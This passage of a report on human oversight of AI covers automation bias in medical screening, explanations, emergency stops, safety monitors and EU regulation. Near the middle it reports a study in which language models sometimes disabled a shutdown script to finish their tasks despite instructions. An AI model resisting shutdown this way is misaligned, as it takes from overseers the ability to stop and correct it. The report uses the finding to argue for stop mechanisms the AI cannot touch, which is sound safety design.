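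These trials measure how many cancers the whole arrangement finds, while the experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong. An arrangement can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In the example below, the 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues, and the other figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the software flags 850 of them.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
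|---|---|---|
| 850 cancers the software flags | 638 (75%) | 765 (90%) |
| 150 cancers it misses | 106 (71%) | 58 (39%) |
| All 1,000 | 744 | 823 |

The readers find 79 more cancers in total with the system, which a trial would rightly report as a success, but they also miss 48 that they would have found without it. If a software update or a new scanner caused the system to miss more cancers, that 48 would grow, because the readers could not be relied on to catch the additional misses.

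The experiments also contain far more AI errors than clinicians would see in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Taib and colleagues chose cases the software had got wrong. This is a sensible way to measure how people respond to errors, but it makes the overall effect of AI look worse than it is.

Many screening programmes use two independent readings, with further readers settling disagreements in a step called arbitration. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have halved the independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but increased arbitration by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. The extra arbitration would have offset some of the work saved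 on the initial readings.

The study that cites this trial also examined how a second reader treats the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. This is the opposite of automation bias, possibly because a reader who has to give a separate opinion is more critical than one who has to click "accept". Using AI as the first reader was still less accurate overall (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

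Scepticism can also lead reviewers to dismiss correct AI recommendations. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, DOTmed reports. It adds that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, so the radiologists were probably discounting useful warnings.

### Explanations

The most popular remedy is to have the system explain itself, so that the reviewer can see when its reasoning is poor. Image software often does this with a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. The breast radiologist Pesapane warns in an opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that such a map shows which areas mattered but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

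Experiments support the warning. RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* describes a study comparing local explanations, which highlight parts of the patient's image, with global ones, which show how the system reaches its conclusions in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations led physicians to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was accurate.

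A separate experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states short case descriptions with predictions from AI models, some of them systematically biased. Regulators had recommended explanations as a safeguard against such models, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A physician interviewed for MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* said the explanations did not significantly reduce how much the biased predictions harmed clinicians' accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations across their 106 experiments.

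That average may hide a difference between studies that gave participants feedback and those that did not. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. With explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit.

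The explanation is plausible, because people can learn which heatmaps accompany errors only if they find out which cases were errors. But no study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies could be responsible. Feedback will also be hard for many overseers to get. A radiologist may wait years to learn that a woman she cleared had cancer, although the tank operator can dip the tank after every transfer and find out within minutes whether there was an error.

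### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help reviewers decide which recommendations to check more closely. The knee experiment tested this by showing, with each AI diagnosis, how often the system had been right at that level of output, plus a colour to signal low certainty. Before starting, the clinicians saw examples of AI errors and were told not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. They were still misled most often in the range where the displayed confidence was 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence scores either.

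Part of the difficulty is that the scores are easy to misread. Pesapane points out that a score of 87 means an 87% chance of cancer only if someone has checked that 87 of every 100 such cases turn out to be cancer. The knee researchers had calibrated their scores in this way, so poor calibration alone cannot explain their result. When a score is low, the doctor still has a difficult scan and a suggested answer, and that suggestion may influence the doctor more than the low score does. Scores also don't help doctors catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

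### Making the person judge first

If the problem is that people start from the AI's answer, they could record their own before seeing the AI's. Pesapane calls this the protection that requires the fewest resources, but cites no trial. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 review, found that the review literature mostly recommends remedies for bias without evaluating how well they work.

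In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before the advice appeared, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Staff may therefore work around such measures, for example by entering a careless first answer to see the AI's advice.

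In PRAIM, a study of about 460,000 women in Germany's breast screening program, radiologists could read mammograms with an AI system that included a "safety net". If the radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group, but the groups were not randomized, because radiologists chose when to use the system.

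Having the person judge first also helps functional safety by making them a second channel, like the float gauge beside the tank's camera. But it saves no time, because the person does the whole job before the AI contributes, and saving time is the main commercial reason for buying the system.

### Showing the advice only on some cases

The researchers in the knee study proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis when its output fell in a range where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They identified this range from their own experiment, where it covered 16 of the 200 scans, and then calculated what would have happened if clinicians had read those 16 scans without the AI.

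| Outcome in 8,000 readings | All advice shown | Advice on 16 scans withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician misled | 132 | 77 |
| Clinician corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Total errors | 290 | 265 |

Misleading events fell by 42%, but total errors fell by less than 9%, partly because withholding advice also removes some useful corrections. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used the same scans and clinicians to choose the range and estimate its effect, and nobody repeated the readings. The range also differed between specialists and other doctors, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

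*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), another simulation study, found that withholding weak predictions helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing all predictions was preferable when the AI was better. This fits the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues.

The doctor still has to read every scan when advice is withheld. When there are many outputs, a more tempting way to save effort is to have the person check only some of them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of three experts oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the AI handled badly.

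*Check the box!*, an experiment on software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they checked the AI's advice. Selective checking is therefore acceptable only if somebody knows where the errors are, and checking only borderline cases misses confident errors. At the tank, an owner could let routine transfers proceed without approval and reserve the operator's time for unusual ones, but the level switch would then have to catch any wrong reading during a routine transfer.

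### How medical rules rely on the clinician

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain clinical decision support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it expects the maker to explain in plain language what the software is for, which patients and data it covers, how its logic works and how well it performed in validation.

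The exemption's limits are consistent with the evidence. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammography and MRI systems described above remain devices and need the FDA's authorisation. The FDA also excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to review the recommendation. The time budget for an intervention is based on the same reasoning.

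The FDA has become more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance treated such software as a device. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The clinician then has one answer to accept or reject, as did the radiologists who performed so poorly in Dratsch's study.

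The condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, while the experiments test whether they do so successfully. The radiologists in Dratsch's study could see the whole mammogram, which is as complete a basis for independent judgement as a reader can have. A maker can satisfy the condition with good documentation and never measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject. For AI products that remain devices, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts adopted a better principle in 2021. This guidance asks developers to focus on the performance of the human and AI together, but it does not set a required rate for detecting wrong recommendations.

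In the European Union, a clinician's involvement does less to reduce a manufacturer's regulatory obligations. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, even if a doctor makes every decision. Devices in that class normally need assessment by an outside body, and those that use AI will generally also be high-risk systems under the AI Act. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that automation bias can turn the clinician into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output, and that real oversight requires knowledge, authority, time, information and enough independence to challenge the result.

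Neither system of rules can settle the matter with a single check before sale. When *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, the alarm threshold needed recalibrating because the incoming images differed from the earlier data. An update to the scanner or the software could cause a similar shift later. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues used to a good system might overlook such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its patients, which would reveal a decline without relying on the people reading the scans to notice it.

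## Override, stop and safe state

A radiologist can reject an AI system's wrong suggestion without harm because nobody has treated the patient yet. When an AI system acts by itself, the overseer has to interrupt or correct an action already under way, and has fewer options as it proceeds.

### Four intervention functions

The four intervention functions in the draft European standard differ in how long they remain available. The insulin pump that AESIA (2025) uses as a running example in its guide to Article 14 illustrates the difference. Suppose the pump's AI system reads a blood sugar sensor, proposes large doses for the patient to confirm and gives small ones by itself.

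| Function | Example | Once the insulin is in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The patient ignores a proposed dose of 6 units | Impossible, because there is no longer a proposal to ignore |
| Override | The patient cancels a dose halfway through and sets a smaller one | Impossible for the insulin already delivered, possible for the rest |
| Reverse | The patient restores a setting that the system changed overnight | Possible for the setting, impossible for the dose |
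| Safe state transition | The pump drops the AI's doses and returns to a fixed rate chosen by a doctor | Possible, but prevents only further harm |

A patient who has received too much insulin can eat sugar. This counteracts the dose without reversing it, and it works only if the patient is awake and notices in time. Likewise, the tank operator can pump liquid back only before the tank overflows.

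AESIA considers that the abilities to override and interrupt a system determine the level of human oversight. For an irreversible action, these abilities are of little use unless the overseer can use them before the action is complete. Designers can give the overseer more time to intervene by dividing the action into steps. If a pump delivers a 6-unit dose at one unit a minute, a patient who notices a mistake after two minutes can still prevent two-thirds of the dose.

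### The emergency stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions a "stop" button, and ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, has detailed rules for one. The stop function must be available at all times and take priority over all other functions in every operating mode. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. Releasing the button afterwards must not restart the machine. Restarting must require a separate start command.

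Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop complements guards and protective devices but never replaces them. A stop button is therefore not meant to be the main protection a provider offers against an AI system's errors.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | What happens | Suitable for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine's drives lose power immediately | Yes |
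| 1 | The drives use power to brake, then lose it once the machine has stopped | Yes |
| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a stop and keep their power | No |

The best stop category depends on the machine. A heavy roller might coast for 20 seconds after losing power but stop in 3 seconds if its motor brakes it, so Category 1 would be safer. If the braking electronics could fail, the designer also needs a timer that cuts the power regardless. Category 2 is useful for short pauses in production but unsuitable for emergencies, because a machine that still has power can move again on a faulty command.

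### Why the stop must bypass the AI

In a typical emergency stop circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button to a safety relay. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart. The relay then opens two switches in series, either of which can cut power to the motor. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The relay checks that both switches have opened and blocks a restart if one has stuck.

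None of these parts needs the AI system to receive, interpret or accept a message. If the button instead sent a request to the AI's software, a crash or an overloaded processor could block the request when the overseer most needed it. The same fault could then both cause the dangerous movement and disable the protection against it.

An AI system with access to its own stop mechanism may also interfere with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave language models simple tasks while a script was due to shut them down. Several models sometimes disabled the script to finish their tasks, even when instructed not to. These were software experiments with 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a factory robot would interfere with its stop mechanism. The models could disable the script because it was a file they could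 edit, but editing files could not have closed a relay that a person had opened.

A remote stop button needs another safeguard, because a lost radio connection can block the command. Usually, the control station sends a regular signal, and the machine stops if the signal does not arrive in time. The time limit adds to the stopping time. At 2 m/s, a robot that waits half a second for a missing signal travels a metre before it begins to brake.

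### States and control transfer

Somebody has to be in control while a stop takes the machine from one state to another. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), provides a framework for controllability, which means that a person or another external agent can intervene in how the system functions. It covers how to observe the system's state, how the state changes, how control passes from one party to another and what resources that takes, and how to respond to uncertainty during the transfer. It also covers how to verify and validate these arrangements.

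The tank could have four states: automatic filling, manual filling, stopping and stopped. When the operator presses the stop button, the system enters "stopping" and stays there until sensors confirm that the pump is off and the valve is shut. If the display showed "stopped" as soon as the button sent its signal, an operator might walk away while liquid was still flowing through a jammed valve. The designer must also decide which state changes the AI system may make. A sensible rule would let it move the tank from filling to stopping but allow only a person to restart filling.

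Transfers have drawbacks, such as a spoiled batch or the minutes an operator needs to understand the plant, and these affect whether people use the controls at all. An operator who loses a day's production with every stop will hesitate to press the button on a suspicion, so a controlled pause that preserves the batch may lead to earlier intervention.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Many of these principles will be law in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, starts to apply. A correction published in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the new date. The Commission must also write further AI requirements for machinery, which can follow as late as August 2028.

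The regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. It also bars the machine and its operator from changing the machine's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot would therefore be allowed to learn a shorter route, but not to operate dangerously close to people.

Extra rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended evolution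 in behaviour that is foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour are also among six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess, according to the European Parliament's summary. However, Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". A camera with a fixed neural network that stops a saw could avoid the compulsory assessment if the term covers only models that keep learning in service, but not if it covers any behaviour that results from machine learning. Intertek warns that the term may cover much more than many technologists assume, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

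Where relevant, the regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors or warehouse trucks, to have a supervisory function through which a person receives information and alerts remotely. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

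The supervisor can use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further, requiring that an overseer also be able to override or reverse an output. The difference is at least partly deliberate, because someone steering remotely with a poor view could create a new hazard. The Commission will have to reconcile the two sets of powers when it adds the AI requirements to machinery law.

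The supervisor may give these commands only when the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly. This restriction is reasonable for starting or moving the machine, but read literally it also prohibits a remote stop when the camera fails. The safest way to meet the requirement is to make the machine stop automatically as soon as the supervisor loses the view.

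The European Union treats this supervisor as a secondary protection. Its regulation defines the supervision as "non permanent" and requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both. Elsewhere, the regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is consistent with evidence that people monitor uneventful systems poorly.

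Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk AI system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements until dedicated machinery standards for high-risk AI exist. The draft standard on human oversight may therefore influence machine design as well.

### The Cruise collision

A stop is safe only if the stopped condition is safe and the equipment stays in it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, reaching 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

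The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise's directors, and the engineering company Exponent provided a technical analysis. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the system did not keep track of her after the impact.

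Pulling over is often right, and SAE International asks that automated vehicles aim for a safe stopping place for the same reason. But before pulling over, the system must reliably detect that nobody is under or against the car, and the Cruise system had just misinterpreted the event on which its choice depended. After a collision with a person, or one that the system cannot interpret, a better default is to stay still until somebody has checked. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary in such cases.

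A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the second movement. At an average of half its top speed, the car would have covered the 6 m in about 3.5 seconds. In that time, the supervisor would have had to see the woman on a video feed, realise that the car was about to move, and send a command over a mobile network. Remote staff could have helped if the car had been designed to wait for their permission before moving again after a collision.

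The car's first stop resembled a Category 2 stop, because the driving system could still power the wheels. IEC 60204-1 does not cover road vehicles, but its reason for excluding Category 2 stops from emergency use applies here. A vehicle that has hit someone should need a separate decision before it can move again.

### When stopping is dangerous

For some equipment, no stopped state is safe. During take-off, an aircraft can stop on the runway only up to a speed called V1, which pilots calculate before each flight. If an engine fails below V1, they can abandon the take-off. Above V1, the remaining runway may be too short, so they take off on the other engine. The safe response to the same failure can therefore change within a second or two. Once the aircraft is flying, the safe state is continued controlled flight, so an overseer who switches off an AI system must have something else to fly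 the aircraft.

A ventilator that stops can leave a patient without oxygen within minutes. Its safe state needs an alarm and another way for the patient to breathe, such as a simpler ventilation mode or a nurse with a hand-operated bag. If the design relies on the nurse, the hospital has not reached a safe state until the nurse is at the bedside, even if the machine has already reported its fault. An insulin pump allows more time, but a person who produces no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours of a complete stop, so the pump in the earlier example returns to a fixed rate instead of switching off.

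Cutting all power to the reactor described earlier would also stop its cooling pump, so an emergency stop there should shut off the ingredients and keep the cooling running. The EU's Machinery Directive, which applies until the new regulation replaces it, does not require an emergency stop device on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

Designers should define the safe state for each hazard and each phase of operation, then check how the equipment reaches it and how long it can stay there, which for a ventilator running on its battery may be 30 minutes.

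### Automatic monitors

When a hazard leaves no time for a person to act, a simple automatic monitor can take control. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the equipment because it performs best, and a switching rule determines when a simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, replaces it. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

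This design avoids a difficulty that the IET identifies. Safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. Engineers cannot usually prove this for a neural network, but they may be able to for a short program that compares a few measurements with fixed limits. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the sensors they use. The AI system can make any kind of error, provided it cannot alter or disable these parts.

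At the tank, the simple controller needs only to stop the pump and shut the inlet valve. Suppose the rim is at 200 cm and the pump can raise the level by at most 12 cm a minute. The monitor reads a float gauge every 5 seconds, the gauge may be wrong by 2 cm, and the valve takes 25 seconds to close. The monitor must take over when:

measured level + gauge error + (fastest rise × total delay) ≥ height of the rim

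With a total delay of 30 seconds, the level can rise another 6 cm after it reaches the limit, so the monitor must act at 200 − 2 − 6 = 192 cm. Acting only when the gauge shows 200 cm would cause a spill even if every part worked.

The calculation uses the fastest possible rise because the AI system might open the valve fully just after a reading. For any equipment, the switch must happen while the simple controller can still recover from the worst thing the AI could do before the next check. This makes the monitor cautious, so it will stop the AI at 192 cm even if the tank is filling slowly and the level could safely have gone higher. A monitor that also measured the flow could let the level rise further in such cases, but it would need another sensor, which can fail.

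If the AI took back control as soon as the level fell below 192 cm, it could repeatedly push the tank to the limit. Requiring a person to reset the monitor before the AI regains control prevents this and ensures that somebody learns of the problem.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter is an example of such protection, although it is conventional automation and oversees a human pilot rather than an AI. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the jet dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. *Aviation Week* published the cockpit recording that September.

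The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, because a pilot flying low on purpose would switch off protection that interfered too often. Its designers ranked not causing harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. An automatic monitor for AI has the same problem in commercial use. A warehouse manager whose robots stop for every drifting plastic sheet will want to raise the limits or bypass the monitor.

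### What the monitor cannot do

Automatic monitors are faster and more consistent than people. The tank's monitor checks the level 17,280 times a day and responds the same way at any hour. Its checks do not become less strict after a year in which the AI system has performed well, and engineers can test it thousands of times to estimate how often it will fail. The case for automatic protection is very strong when someone has defined the hazard in advance and a reliable sensor can measure it.

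People are better than the monitor at noticing hazards nobody listed. The monitor will not stop the AI from filling the tank with the wrong liquid as long as the level stays below 192 cm. An operator may notice the smell, the label on the delivery truck or a driver who seems confused. Such observations are unreliable, but a level limit cannot replace them.

A monitor also depends on its inputs. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system described earlier, followed a fairly simple rule and pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor was wrong. The pilots had other evidence of the error, but MCAS used only that sensor. A monitor that can move equipment therefore needs limits on how far it can act, and more than one source of data if a false action could be dangerous.

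Perception is a harder problem, because a verified braking rule is of little use if the vehicle relies solely on a neural network to detect pedestrians and the network fails to detect one. Designers can partly avoid this by making the monitor react to any solid object in the vehicle's path, however the AI has labelled it. Such a monitor might have braked for the pedestrian in Tempe while Uber's software was still reclassifying her. It would also brake for some harmless objects, and sudden braking on a motorway is itself risky.

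With a monitor in place, people work mostly before and after an emergency. Engineers choose the limits and must revisit them when the equipment changes, since a faster pump would make the 192 cm limit too high. Operators investigate each activation before allowing a restart, and deal with hazards the monitor does not cover. They can do most of this without having to act within seconds, which suits human judgement better than waiting to press a button.

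They should also track how often the monitor acts. The tank's target of one failure in 200 demands assumed one demand every five years. If the model drifts and the monitor has to act once a year, the tank will overflow five times as often, even though the monitor works as well as before. The more frequent activations are a warning before anything spills, but an operator who resets the monitor each time without asking why it acted would miss it.

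## Staffing, authority and responsibility

An operator who resets the tank's monitor without finding out why it acted may be careless, but may also have no time to investigate, nobody to report to, or a manager who complains about every delay. A better display would not solve these staffing and management problems. Before an interface can work, the deployer has to provide enough people, train them, let them stop the system, and support them when they do.

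An operator who works 1,600 hours a year covers 18% of its 8,760 hours, so a plant that runs around the clock and names only one overseer has none for the other 82%. Filling the post day and night takes about 5.5 people, or 11 if two people alternate half-hour watches, the schedule that kept detection steady in Mackworth's experiment.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

Paragraph 2 of *Article 26*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms. The table gives one practical interpretation of them for the tank.

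| What the overseer needs | At the tank | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The operator can tell without the AI's help whether a level is plausible | The operator cannot explain how the float gauge works |
| Training | The operator has practised on this system, including cases where the AI is wrong | Training consisted of reading the manual |
| Authority | The operator may stop a transfer without asking anyone | Operators phone a manager before pressing the button |
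| Support | The operator has relief, time to investigate and an engineer to call | The same person also runs two other units |

Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the law sets no staffing level. The provider's instructions for use may supply some of the missing detail. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German electrical engineering association VDE expects the European standard to cover what those instructions should say about overseers' competence. Deployers have to follow the instructions, so a clear competence requirement in them would be hard to ignore.

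Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the company, but the operator on shift will often be the first to have reason to suspect a problem. A company that discourages operators from stopping the system therefore makes its own legal duty harder to meet.

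The 2026 amendments did not change the first two paragraphs, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof that they comply and assume that is enough. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can see whether a company has assigned and trained somebody, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can override the system. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the knee MRI experiment supports him. Its clinicians were qualified and had seen examples of the AI's errors, and the AI still misled them.

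Records of what overseers have done are better evidence. If nobody has stopped a transfer in a year, an inspector should ask whether there was ever a reason to stop one, and how the last person who did was treated.

### The softened literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act sets a more general duty on AI literacy, covering staff who work with any AI system, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the amending regulation, a stringent duty did not suit every company and added to the burden on smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend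 common objectives.

The softer wording of Article 4 affects overseers of high-risk systems less than it affects staff not covered by Article 26, which still requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. A deployer therefore cannot use Article 4 to excuse an overseer who does not understand the system.

Machinery is one such case, and the amended Article 2 also excludes high-risk AI in machinery from the literacy duty. Read literally, the AI Act therefore gives the person overseeing an AI-controlled press no right to training of either kind.

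### Four conditions and one operator

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of what makes an overseer effective. It starts from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and sets four conditions that an overseer must meet.

Suppose the tank operator has a working stop button, but the company deducts €500 from their bonus for every stop to limit lost production. During a transfer, the camera estimate and the float gauge reading begin to diverge.

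| Condition | Meaning | Does the operator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Yes, because the button works |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | Partly, because the operator sees the disagreement but not its cause |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on any available action and carry it out | Yes, if the operator is rested and alert |
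| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight | Doubtful, because the penalty gives lost production too much weight |

Despite the penalty, the operator can press the button and the pump will stop. Sterz and colleagues would count this as a real but unattractive option, as distinct from a "pseudo-option" such as a broken stop button. The penalty affects the operator's intentions rather than their power to stop the system, so an inspector who tests only the button will not find the problem.

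Suppose a stop costs the company €20,000 and a spill costs it €2 million. The company then gains from a stop whenever the chance of a spill is above 1%. The operator loses €500 by stopping and would lose, say, €2,000 in pay after a spill, so the operator gains financially from stopping only when the chance is above 25%. In the earlier alarm example, one alarm in eight was real at the middle threshold setting. If the operator cannot check further, the company should want a stop after every such alarm, but the operator would lose less money on average by never stopping. Most operators care about more than their pay and would stop at a lower chance of a spill than 25%, but the penalty still discourages stops that would benefit the company.

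Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in recruitment, where one manager must both find the best candidates and correct the AI's unfair rankings. At the tank, the company could make someone else responsible for the production target, or no longer reduce the operator's bonus for stops. It already accepts occasional false trips from a level switch in exchange for protection, and can accept an operator's unnecessary stops for the same reason.

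People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if operators must write a short report only when they override the system, one who could not justify an override in writing may let a wrong output stand. The company could ask for an equally short explanation when an operator decides not to stop the system after an alarm.

Overseers also need a reason to care about the work. In a study by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked AI grading wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its results, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. An interface can help with all four, but management has to define the role and provide the other overseers.

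Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible. An overseer is therefore effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. The operator can be responsible for a spill even though the company's penalty discouraged the stop. More than one person can be responsible on this account, and the managers share the responsibility because they knew about the penalty and could have removed it. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition is not a blueprint for legal responsibility.

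### Three layers of oversight

An operator can stop a transfer but cannot change the bonus scheme. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, each with different people and powers. The hospital examples in the table are theirs.

| Layer | In a hospital | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: correcting or stopping individual outputs | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient | The operator stops a transfer |
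| Systemic: changing the AI, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm | A system designer watches for drift over many cases and retrains the model | An engineer finds that operators rarely stop after an alarm and has the penalty removed |
| Compliance: enforcing legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining | A safety officer suspends use because the night shift has no trained overseer |

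Approvers, supervisors and responders work in the real-time layer. A reviewer belongs to the systemic layer only if somebody acts on the reviewer's findings.

The layers catch different failures. One odd tank-level reading looks like a fluke to the operator on duty, but an engineer who reads the logs from every shift may see six in a month. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for only six months in most cases. That is too short to reveal that a camera misreads the tank every winter, so a careful deployer will keep them for longer.

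When oversight is divided into layers, the people in each layer may assume that another is dealing with a problem. The definition of oversight by Gaube and colleagues therefore requires it to be deliberate, meaning that a company explicitly assigns people to it. They also say that each person needs clear goals and responsibilities. Uber had the equipment for systemic oversight, but managers rarely checked the recordings of test operators, so this oversight hardly took place.

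### The case against oversight policies

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a company could supply all this and still ask for something people cannot do. The paper examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others stress that officials keep their discretion or require their meaningful involvement.

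Green argues that these policies let governments use flawed algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. If so, the condition protects nobody, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from those who chose it to the staff who work with it. Sterz and colleagues add that the overseers are often the experts the AI was meant to outperform.

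"Unable" is too strong for safety work in general, since clinicians in the knee experiment reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong. But a measure that fails a third of the time has a risk reduction factor of 3, and a policy that treats it as a dependable safeguard would do what Green describes.

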